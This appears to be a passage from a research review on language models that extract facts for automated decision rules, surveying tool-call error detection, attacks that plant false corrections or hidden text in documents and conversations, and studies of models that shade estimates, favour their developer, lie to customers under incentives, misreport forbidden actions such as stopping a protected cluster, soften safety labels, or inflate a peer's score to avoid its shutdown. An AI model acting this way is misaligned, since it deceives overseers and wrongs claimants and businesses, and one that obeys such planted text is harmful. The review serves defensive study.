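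The refund call would be hard for such a judge, since "48231" and "£42" both appear in the email. One remedy was to have a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down the value it expected. With that note, all four judges scored above 0.98 on the 257 cases, even when the source was hidden from them.

### Looking for errors inside the model

Another approach ignores the text of the call and examines the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish correct calls from wrong ones:

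`P(wrong) = σ(w · z + b)`

Here `z` is the list of activations in one layer at the last token of the call. Training sets the weights `w` and the constant `b`, and `σ` converts the result into a probability.

The team ran each of 18 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 750 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. About 3–9% of each model's calls contained wrong but plausible values. The team then set aside the least accurate models and trained a separate probe on every fifth layer of the rest.

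Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, meaning that a wrong call had more than an 80% chance of getting a higher error score than a correct one. They worked best in the middle and later layers. Their AUROC was on average about 0.06 higher on the 70-billion-parameter models than on models of around 8 billion. Among the smaller models, accuracy and probe quality were almost unrelated, so the difference doesn't seem to come from larger models making better calls.

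A probe with an AUROC above 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes on the largest models also had to flag about 34% of the correct ones. For the smaller models, the figure was 50–60%. Suppose a large model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong. The probe catches 90 of them and raises 306 false alarms, so more than three in four alarms are false. That might be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check by software, but hardly if it sends the case to a person.

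In one test, the team trained probes only on missing arguments, wrong types and broken syntax, and the probes still detected wrong values, unnecessary calls and invented names. They again did at least as well on larger models. A program can label the training errors automatically, so a developer might be able to build a detector for wrong values that no schema can check, without anyone labelling examples of them by hand.

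Transferring a probe to new tools is harder. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a similar probe on Qwen3-4B to detect ungrounded arguments, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.62 on real-world APIs. This doesn't conflict with the finding of Yeats and colleagues, who changed the type of error but stayed within one benchmark.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did much better by training a small add-on that reads the same activations and names the suspect field. Its AUROC was 0.97 on familiar scenarios and 0.93 on the new APIs. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of acceptable calls, it caught 39% of the ungrounded ones, compared with 4% for the plain probe. The add-on's average confidence that the call was ungrounded rose from 16% to 95% once the model had written the name of a field it had no information for, before it had written any value.

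But on a second model, the add-on's AUROC on the new APIs was only 0.65. The add-on also depends on the underlying model detecting that something is missing. When a user gave a time but no date, the model sometimes anchored on the time and invented the date, and the add-on missed the error. The toaster refund may be even harder to detect, because the agent had a figure for every field. All of these methods need access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models generally don't have.

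### From wrong arguments to wrong decisions

These error rates don't measure how often decisions are wrong. Some of the errors have no effect. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), about a small model for phones, reviewed calls that its own scoring had marked wrong. In one common type, the model left out an optional setting, such as `create_chooser: false` when sending an email, but the phone would have done the same thing either way.

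Other errors change the gate's answer only in some cases. For the mixed-up refund, it depends on the prices and the limit.

| Kettle (correct refund) | Toaster (refund requested) | Limit | Correct call | Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24 | £42 | £50 | Allow | Allow | Same decision, £18 too much |
| £24 | £42 | £30 | Allow | Block | Fail-closed error |
| £42 | £24 | £30 | Block | Allow | Fail-open error |

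In the first row, the amount isn't decisive, so the error wouldn't be included in a count of wrong decisions, but the shop still loses £18. The order number isn't decisive in any row, because the rule never uses it, but a wrong one attaches the refund to the wrong purchase. A gate that looked up the order in the shop's database wouldn't necessarily help, since order 48231 exists and did cost £42. On the Eastbrook claim form, a wrong fact did harm only by changing the decision, whereas an argument in a tool call also determines what happens after the gate approves the call.

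The studies mostly only compare a call with an answer key. Xu and colleagues can report that a model got a date wrong, but not whether the error moved the date across a deadline. The closest example of a decisive error is Chethan's bonding station, where the invented identifier reversed the answer, but that is one incident. A benchmark of this kind already stores both the correct call and the model's call, so adding gate rules and running the gate on both would show how often the two decisions differ, and in which direction.

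## Attack experiments in which outsiders change what the model extracts

An accidental misreading often leaves the decision unchanged, but an outsider who wants a particular decision will try to make the model misreport the decisive fact in a way that produces it. Researchers have tested such attacks by carrying them out and counting how often models report what the attacker wanted.

### Three letters to the same office

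Suppose three people who each earn £1,570 a month before deductions write to the Eastbrook office. The first states her pay correctly but hides a line in the letter telling any software to record a lower figure. The second falsely claims that the office checked her income last week. The third writes that she earns £1,380 before deductions.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what a careful clerk would record after reading the same page.

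| | Hidden instruction | False precondition | Plain lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field affected | Gross income | Income checked | Gross income |
| A careful clerk records | £1,570 | No | £1,380 |
| The model records | £1,380 | Yes | £1,380 |
| Extraction error? | Yes | Yes | No |

The letter with the false precondition is evidence only that the claimant says a check took place, but the model recorded her claim as a fact about the office's own procedure. With the plain lie, the model copied the declared figure correctly, as a more accurate model would. The office needs another source for her income, such as an employer's record, just as it did when clerks read the letters.

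The schema partly determines which case applies. If the field were called `verified_gross_income`, filling it from the letter alone would be an extraction error, because the letter does not verify the income.

*Attacks by Content* (2025) also distinguishes attacks that give an agent instructions from attacks that mislead it with false information, such as a false refund policy on a website. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) likewise lists misinformation separately from prompt injection in its training data.

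A filter that searches for commands can catch only the letter with the hidden instruction, and it may miss even that. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions and about twice as many harmless ones. PromptGuard, a prompt-injection filter, missed many of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. Extraction can discard the evidence that a passage was invisible on the page, such as its colour or position. A detector that also used the file's structure did much better, with an F1 score of 0.960, though the researchers warn that this does not establish broad robustness outside the benchmark.

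### Checking the output against a planted sentence

Checking that a fact appears in the source can catch facts the model invented, but not false facts that an outsider wrote into the source.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn written access policies into a graph of permissions that a rule engine can enforce. The models supply rules instead of the facts of a case, but the engine depends on their output in the same way. A separate program, the verifier, checks that the graph reflects every sentence in the policy and that every permission traces back to a sentence. When the team deliberately damaged the graphs in 918 ways, the verifier detected 915 of the changes, including every permission that no sentence supported.

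The team then added 24 adversarial sentences to the policy of a conference-management system. Some stated a false permission outright, some worked indirectly, and some contained instructions. For 16 of them, the pipeline produced the access grant the attacker wanted, and for 19 it produced a well-formed permission of some kind. The verifier accepts such permissions by design, because it compares the graph with the text, and the planted sentence is in the text. Handschuh and colleagues' quotation check has the same limit.

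With only 24 sentences, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The paper also gives one combined figure for three types of sentence that cause different failures. If a document falsely says that reviewers may open a file and the model records that permission, the model has correctly extracted a false statement. Protecting against this requires controlling who can edit the policy, or having an expert review each new permission beside its source sentence.

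A document can also cause a wrong extraction without containing anything false. In another test, the team widened permissions for one item, such as a patient's ID number, to cover the whole record, including the password and security question. The verifier missed 109 of 120 such changes. Habib and colleagues note that an ordinary extraction error can widen a permission in this way, and that wording that runs several items together makes the error more likely. Someone who controls the wording could presumably exploit that.

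Once a permission is in the graph, the engine enforces it exactly. The team loaded a graph from a different policy into the reference engine published by NIST, the US standards agency, and the engine's decisions matched the graph in all 55 test requests.

### Corrections work better than commands

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested which kinds of planted text work best. Five models turned industrial documents, such as supplier quotes, inspection notes and shipping manifests, into structured records or summaries. The team planted text in the document or added it to the end of the prompt, and 65.1% of the 3,000 attacks succeeded.

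The table shows success rates by type of attack. The first column of figures gives the lowest and highest rates across six tasks, averaged over all five models.

| Aim of the planted text | Range across tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a true value with a false one | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Leave information out | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Break the required format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
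| Leak information | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Override the original instructions | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

(The 63% is worked out from GPT-4o's average over the five types.)

False corrections succeeded most often in every task. Overt commands to override the instructions succeeded in 47.7% of trials overall, the lowest rate of the five attack types. Watson and colleagues suggest that a command to abandon the task is easy to recognise as an attack, whereas a note that a figure needs correcting resembles what real users tell models every day. These corrections are still instructions, but they work partly by giving the model false information.

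This ranking is bad for a rule engine because the false values that succeed most often are also the errors that a schema check cannot stop. An attacker can also benefit from an omission, for example if a rule clears a shipment unless the record lists a restricted substance.

The exact rates deserve less weight than the ranking. Someone who can only send a letter can only place an attack inside the document, where attacks succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% at the end of the prompt. Three of the five models are small, and GPT-4o is old. The paper also gives the Claude model two different names, "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" and "Claude Sonnet 5".

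The 45% for Claude may be too high, because the team scored attacks by searching the output for telltale text. In one procurement task, Claude kept the true price of $11,040 but added a note describing the false price that someone had tried to insert. A simple search for the false price would match that note and count the failed attack as a success. The paper doesn't say whether the scoring allowed for this.

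### When software and people see different content

An attacker can also change what the model receives without giving it any instruction. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. People see these files as an office program displays them, but a language model usually receives text extracted by another program, which can differ from what people see. In one spreadsheet, a cell stores 1,000,000 but a display setting makes it appear as $1,000. Six of seven tools that extract text from spreadsheets passed on the stored value.

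Li built five attacks on such differences. The first was the altered amount. The second added a claim that only software would read, and the third placed a safety limit where people would see it but some software would not. The fourth changed the order of words on a slide, and the fifth reversed the meaning of a single word. In October 2026, Li tried each attack ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and the altered amount succeeded in 88% of its 80 trials.

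To test whether the models were reasoning badly, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the five attacks and a neutral question about it. All three models gave the attacker's answer in every trial, and none flagged a total a thousand times larger than the one on screen. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but the extracted items were inflated by the same factor, so the sum matched. When the text matched what people saw, all three models answered correctly every time.

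Little in the files indicated an attack. In an honest budget with a "thousands" heading, the stored million is the true amount and the displayed $1,000 is shorthand for it. Ordinary files also use the same features. Li found display settings that materially changed a value in 7% of 917 real spreadsheets, and hidden text in 7% of 1,000 Word documents. A filter that flagged every such file would raise many false alarms, and even an honest file can mislead a model.

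The results depended heavily on how the file reached the model. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials, compared with 24% for Claude Code, which unpacked the files and inspected their parts. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose a model, one of the four models tested also looked at an image of the page and resisted all five attacks. Li also wrote a program that reconstructs the visible content before the model reads it. The program recovered the correct version of all 28 additional attack files and flagged 5 of 193 ordinary documents.

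A quotation check would pass the inflated total, but a person comparing the record with the spreadsheet on screen would notice the difference immediately. The danger is greatest when one person approves the document and another relies on the model's output.

### Customers who claim that a check has already happened

Some outsiders can talk to the model directly. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) simulated airline customers who wanted something the rules forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. One group of customers simply asked. Another used several language models to study the airline's policy, invent a claim that would help their case, such as having insurance they had never bought, and decide which true facts to leave out.

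When GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent, the simple requests led to a forbidden action in 42.5% of trials, emotional appeals in 50%, and the planned deception in 70%. Removing the component that planned the deception lowered the 70% rate to 46.6%, while removing the one that chose what to conceal lowered it only to 67.5%. Inventing a precondition therefore seems to have helped the attack far more than hiding an inconvenient fact, at least on these 20 tasks.

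The agents did better at a shop that required them to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action and gave them a tool for doing so. Planned deception succeeded against GPT-4o in 2.5% of trials and against Qwen2.5, the weakest agent, in 31.7%. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the tool may not explain the improvement.

These models are old, and a newer study found that false claims had much less effect. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 24 airline requests that it should refuse. The study ran each request four times and counted it as a success only if the agent handled it correctly every time. It also tested a verifier, a second model that reads the conversation and is supposed to trust tool results over the customer's word.

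| Pressure on the agent | Agent alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Customer says a supervisor approved the request | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Customer says the identity check and other steps are already done | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Planted approval note in the airline's own data | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The false claims hardly changed the unprotected agent's score, and differences of one or two requests could easily be chance. The verifier helped in every condition, although its score was lowest when the customer claimed a supervisor's approval.

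One likely reason for the gap between the studies, besides the newer model, is that Kang and colleagues reused the same claims for every request. A customer who falsely says she has proved her identity still has a nonrefundable ticket, so the lie doesn't get her a refund. In the older study, customers chose lies to fit the rule that blocked their request. The small effect in the newer study is therefore weak evidence that a well-chosen lie would fail against GPT-5.4.

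Distrusting what customers say doesn't protect against errors in facts that the agent supplies. In tests without any attack, Kang and colleagues examined two forbidden calls that their verifier had let through. The verifier had accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a fare difference in one case, and its statement that a certain flight existed in the other. Both statements were wrong, and only the booking system stopped the calls.

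None of these agents had a rule engine. If they had, the lie about insurance would change the decision only if the agent wrote something like `insured=true` in a field that the engine uses. An engine that looked up the booking itself would never receive the customer's claim.

### What turns up on live web pages

Researchers built all of these attacks to succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports a search for instructions that other people had already placed on the web. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

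Most of the instructions were crude. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. More than half were meant to disrupt the software reading the page. People placed thousands of them to protect their data or detect bots. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, the category closest to a claimant who wants a favourable decision, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

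The injections also rarely worked when the team asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. In six cases, a model recognised the attack but still followed the planted instruction.

The survey is good evidence that injections exist outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence about subtle ones. The team searched for 3,963 known phrases, most of which people use to give a model overt commands, so the finding that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task partly reflects the choice of phrases. A page with a deliberately false refund policy contains none of those phrases, and neither does a spreadsheet with a misleading total. Khodayari and colleagues call their count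 a lower bound and say they may have missed implicit manipulation. The archive also contains public web pages, not the letters, invoices and conversations that a benefits office or a shop receives.

Injections would probably work better against an extractor than they did in the summarising task. Watson and colleagues' results suggest that an attack is more likely to work when it fits what the model was asked to do. A false correction to an invoice fits with reading invoices, whereas a demand for random numbers is unrelated to summarising a page.

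### From success rates to wrong decisions

The number of wrong decisions an attack causes depends on how many people try it as well as how often it works when tried. Suppose Eastbrook receives 10,000 letters, and five contain a false correction that changes the decision if the attack works. At Claude's 45% success rate, about two claims would be decided wrongly. In the earlier example, a model that sometimes confused take-home pay with gross pay caused wrong decisions in 0.4% of claims, which would be 40 here. If 200 letters contained the false correction, it would cause about 90 wrong decisions, more than the confusion over pay.

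None of these studies measured the share of real claims, invoices or refund requests that contain an attack. The web survey can't supply that figure, because many of the injections it found were aimed at software that collects web pages, whereas someone who writes to a benefits office has money at stake. The share could also change over time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report that malicious injections in web archive data rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

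Attackers can also raise their success rate by trying again. In the airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues, planned deception worked in 70% of single trials, but four attempts produced at least one forbidden action on 85% of the tasks. Attackers can copy what works too, as the 54 templates on the web suggest. One successful template could produce the same wrong decision in every claim that uses it, whereas accidental errors are usually scattered over different fields and cases.

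## Experiments on models that shade or falsify what they report

Errors can also lean in one direction without an attack on the system, because the model itself may be biased towards an outcome. To show strategic mislabelling, a researcher needs evidence that the model had the correct fact, predicted what its label would cause, and gave a false label for that reason.

A motivated error, unlike an honest one, depends on what the outcome would be, but the model may not intend it. For example, if a claimant writes that she looks after her mother "most days", a model might put down 35 hours a week because she seems deserving, without ever having settled on a lower number.

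| Test | Honest error | Motivated error without intent | Strategic mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact when nothing depends on it | Often still wrong | Usually closer to the truth | Right |
| Reverse what the fact will cause | Report stays the same | Report shifts | Report shifts |
| Look for a decision to misreport | None | None | Present, but perhaps not written down |

In the second test, known as the paired-prompt method, researchers run the same case many times in two versions that differ only in the consequence of the answer. Any consistent difference between the two sets of reports must then be due to that consequence. Because the method compares averages, it cannot identify which individual reports were biased. It also cannot distinguish deliberate lies from unintended bias.

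### Estimates that decide a donation

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to nine quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. In the prompt, the user asks for the most accurate single number and mentions a bet with a friend. They will donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the median answer the same model gives without the bet, so if the bet has no effect, about half the estimates should fall on each side.

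The bet is easy to write as a rule:

`good_cause if estimate > 30000000`

The model fills in one number, and a fixed rule compares it with a threshold to decide the outcome. Eastbrook's income limit works the same way.

The bias score comes from a simple model of the answers. Suppose a share `b` of them always lands on the favoured side, while the rest split evenly. The favoured side then gets `f = b + (1 − b)/2` of all answers, so:

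`b = 2f − 1`

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means roughly 90% of their answers sent the money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored lowest of the frontier models, at 0.16, or 58% of answers. These scores are a poor basis for ranking developers, because the team designed most of its tasks by trying them on Claude models first, and because a low score may only mean that a model has a weaker preference about the donation.

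In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 could help the good cause only if its estimate was below 40 million. It began its reasoning by calling the bet an attempt at manipulation that it should ignore. It then lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, mostly by reducing the number of spots per giraffe. It had described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of how the user framed the question.

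To measure how often reasoning discloses the bias, the team had another model sort each run by whether its reasoning admitted the bias, mentioned a possible bias, left it out or denied it. Nobody can tell which runs were biased, so the team assumed that as few biased answers as possible came with a denial. For example, if 90 of 100 answers favour the good cause, that implies 80 biased answers. If 45 of the 90 come with reasoning that doesn't deny the bias, at least 35 biased answers must come with a denial. By this count, the reasoning of Claude models denied the bias in a large share of their biased answers. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted theirs. The final answers, which are all that most users read, mostly didn't mention the bias.

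Claude's habit of revising its number until it crosses the threshold looks purposeful, but Betley and colleagues leave open whether the model is dishonest or simply fails to recognise what it is doing. One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should aim above the threshold to support the good cause, which is clear evidence of motive. Yet it had no correct figure to falsify, because nobody knows how many spots there are. The experiment therefore establishes motivated error but not strategic mislabelling.

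The bias can also appear without a moral motive. It was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate merely decided which of the two would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less. Some of the bias may therefore come from a tendency to please whoever is asking. The system prompt from Anthropic's chat service often reduced the bias greatly, and a note that the prompt was an evaluation also reduced it greatly on average. A benefits office with its own prompt could therefore see a different rate.

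### Company names, citations and grades

The same team also tested questions closer to ordinary use. A user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

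Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also leaned towards Anthropic when asked whether any company will reach human-level AI using language models. A model could defend some of the earlier answers by treating the question as one about the named company, but here the prompt only tags a company at the end of a quoted tweet. The models mostly didn't disclose this lean, whereas on the investment question Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest without stating whether it had changed the number.

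A model can also shade a report through its choice of evidence. In one experiment, a user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper were also slightly more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer was Anthropic's. In that case, its reasoning mentioned a possible conflict of interest about 58% of the time, while most other models did so less than 1% of the time. A model extracting facts for a rule engine could do the equivalent by quoting a sentence that helps a claimant and omitting one that hurts the claim, and every quotation would still pass a check against the letter.

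The grading experiment is the closest of these to a software pipeline. Coding agents read a file of questions, each with four answers, and wrote the answer they judged best to another file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them at random to four different models. An unbiased grader would pick each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers credited to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those credited to GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex showed no such preference on the proofs but favoured GPT-4o on a set of general questions. Both agents also favoured the names of more capable models, which looks more like a shortcut for judging quality than a preference for their own developer's models. In 500 runs per agent, neither agent told the user that it had used the names.

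Telling Claude Code and Codex to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Naming the two permitted columns removed it in both. For a fact extractor, the comparable step is to withhold the rules from the model, as the baggage pipeline did, instead of asking the model to ignore them.

In a last experiment, GPT-5.5's preferences had less influence on its choices when it had less room for interpretation. When asked to pick at random between two leisure activities, it tended to pick those it had rated highly in a separate conversation, with a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and choices. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could use a tool that returned the current time as a source of randomness, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. It fell to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool, which left little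 to interpret because heads has an obvious meaning.

### Judges told what their labels will cause

A content gate may depend on one label, with a rule such as `block if verdict == "UNSAFE"`. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that supplies this label becomes more lenient when it is told the consequences. Three open-weight judge models labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each added a short statement of what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the responses.

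The paper reports that judges became no stricter in 58 of 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks. Its detailed tables show 56, including 10 in which nothing changed. The table below gives counts of the comparisons and the average change in the share of responses labelled unsafe.

| Consequence in the prompt | Softer | Unchanged | Stricter | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | 19 | 3 | 2 | −2.2 points |
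| Low scores lead to permanent removal | 15 | 3 | 6 | −1.3 points |
| High scores lead to release to millions of users | 12 | 4 | 8 | −1.2 points |

These shifts are smaller than the paper's averages for each judge and prompt, which range from 2.2 to 3.5 points. The largest single shift was 9.8 points, for DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. In a gate, each lost "unsafe" label would be a fail-open error.

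The pattern is hard to explain as reasoning about consequences. A judge trying to prevent harm should become stricter when an unsafe model might reach millions of people. A judge trying to protect the other model should be more lenient under all three prompts, as these judges were on average, but most lenient when the threat is permanent removal. A more mundane explanation is that any extra paragraph about an important evaluation changes the labels slightly. The experiment cannot rule this out because it has no prompt with an irrelevant paragraph of similar length.

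Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the stakes and found none in 4,560 judgments. I find that count hard to accept because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which I would expect to appear somewhere in thousands of passages about harmful content. Even if the count is right, the lack of any mention of the stakes is as consistent with an unintended shift as with a hidden motive.

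### Lies about facts the model got right

A test for strategic mislabelling must first check that the model can report the fact correctly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, did this for customer-service agents. Each case contains a written policy and a customer record that together determine whether the customer is owed something, such as a refund to a bank card. The model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no incentive. Only the cases it gets right count towards the lie rate.

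The model then handles the customer's request under one of three prompts. The first gives it no reason to lie. The second describes a business goal that favours refusing, without mentioning lying. The third tells it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The table shows how often six of the 18 models made a false claim to a customer who was owed something. The ranges span the rates for customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

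| Model | Neutral question right | No incentive | Business goal | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 2% | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1% | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 1% | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 2% | 52–54% | 86–87% |

This is good evidence that some models knowingly misreport. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could work out the entitlement, and it rarely made false claims without an incentive but did so in half the cases with one. The differences between models are just as important, since several never or almost never made false claims under the same pressure.

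Some of the counted lies concern facts that the neutral question never tested, such as an invented fee. In about a third of the lies told under the business goal, the agent disclosed the correct option at some point. Excluding these lies lowers the average rate from 21.9% to 14.7% across the 15 models with full records.

A correct answer to a neutral question is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a model that can produce a fact may not be guided by it later. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents and found that a model could answer correctly when asked directly, yet make decisions that leaned towards the false answer.

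The motive here comes from the company's prompt, whereas in the donation task it came from the model. For Eastbrook, this suggests a risk in the other direction, that people would be wrongly refused. If the office's prompt mentioned a need to cut spending, a model might start to overlook caring hours.

### False reports after forbidden actions

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact. In one pair, an agent has to cut a cloud-computing bill and finds a costly cluster of machines. The cluster's record states whether anyone may stop it. When stopping it was forbidden, an agent running on the model Muse-Glimmer stopped it anyway and acknowledged in its reasoning that it had broken the policy. It then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. After being refused, it reported that it had not stopped the cluster.

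The table covers four open-weight models. The last column gives the score of a probe trained to recover the decisive fact from the model's activations at the moment of the forbidden action.

| Model | Forbidden action after reading the fact | False report afterwards | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | 0.03 |
| Muse-Glimmer | 3% | 71% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | 0.81 |

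Muse-Glimmer rarely broke the rule but usually misreported it when it did, so roughly 2% of its runs ended in a false report. The two models that misreported most also had the highest probe scores, which fits the view that they misreported knowingly, though four models are too few to establish a link. A follow-up gives stronger evidence. In runs where the agent had asked for permission afterwards, inserting the true activity log just before the report lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting cannot explain most of them.

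Fayyazi and colleagues also found that 70% of reports were false when an agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% otherwise. Much of that gap arises because some models ask afterwards more often than others. Muse-Glimmer often did, and it lied in about 70% of cases whether or not it had asked. Adjusting for model and task lowers the relative risk of a false report from nearly 9 to 2.8.

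For a gate, a false statement made before an action matters more than one made after it. The team examined 894 changes that older models from OpenAI and Anthropic had made to customer records on a public benchmark. Of these, 227 broke policy, and in 26% of those cases the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permissible, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agent made no such statement before any of the 667 permitted changes. The paper describes making these false statements as fabricating the authorisation.

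Honest errors would produce much the same pattern, though. An agent that misreads a booking date will state the wrong date and then make a forbidden change because of it. When a change is permitted, the true facts already support it, so a false justification is much less likely. The contrast between 26% and zero is therefore weak evidence about motive. It shows that wrong preconditions and forbidden actions occur together, and a gate that accepted the agent's account of the booking would have let those changes through.

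Fayyazi and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI's testing that is closer to a deliberate false label. According to the system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, a model marked an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew the equation had not been. An agent that writes `income_checked=true` without checking the income does the same thing in a field that a rule can read.

### Pressure, rewards and missing ways out

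The lie rates above depend heavily on the set-up. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts. One version is neutral, and the other adds pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting goal. In a typical task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the test is whether the agent still claims to have downloaded it. The table averages the results over nine recent models.

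| Type of task | Deceptive runs, neutral | Deceptive runs, with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2% to 37% on the tool tasks, and Claude Opus 5 from 9% to 36%. Those rates are far above the near-zero figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the customer-service test, but the two tests used different standards as well as different models. *DecepEval* counts any misleading statement or action that conflicts with the facts in the prompt, and its judge has to infer the goal behind it. The 31% rate on long projects without inducement suggests that some of these runs are failures to update old records.

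Some inducements are also close to orders. In one, a department requires the agent to preserve an assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that then hides contrary evidence may be following instructions more than pursuing its own aim. Still, the pairs show that circumstances change what a model reports when the facts stay the same, so honest error is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

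More pressure didn't always produce more deception. With only a reward to pursue, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of runs. When pressure, a conflicting goal and weak checking were added, the rate fell to 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The most likely reason is that a heavy-handed prompt looks like a request to cheat. Tests that use such prompts could therefore make a model look safer than it is on ordinary tasks with a mild reward.

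Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, removed a model's honest options one at a time. GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help with billing but could not open the billing records. While it could still drop the role, redirect the customer or share what it knew, it fabricated nothing in 360 turns, even when threatened with shutdown. After the team took away the data and penalised leaving the role, GPT-4o began to invent technical faults, including a delayed hand-off to a billing module that did not exist. It fabricated claims in six of eight long sessions.

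This tells us little about intent, because the researchers had blocked the honest options, the harshest prompts supplied fragments of error messages to complete, and GPT-4o is an old model. The result is more useful as a warning about schemas. A mandatory yes-or-no field with no "unknown" option also leaves an extractor without an honest answer whenever the letter doesn't contain the information.

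### Would a model mislabel facts for a rule engine?

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model fills in fields for a fixed rule engine while researchers change only what the engine will do with them. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises what may be the closest work, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, in which models inflated another model's evaluation score to keep it above the shutdown threshold.

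There are good reasons to expect the other findings to carry over. The donation task already has a number, a threshold and a fixed consequence, so adding a program to compare the number with the threshold would not change the model's task. The grading agents shaded their choices in a data file, without any conversation. Benefit claims also involve people in need, and Betley and colleagues found that a preference for morally good outcomes, among other values, leaks into estimates.

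These findings may not apply to extraction, which often leaves a model little freedom. A model estimating giraffe spots can adjust several unknown quantities and still sound reasonable. If a payslip states a gross income of £1,570, the model cannot reasonably report £1,380, and anyone who opens the payslip can see the error. The extracting model may also never see the rule, and it usually has no business goal. In the customer-service test, models without such a goal made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases.

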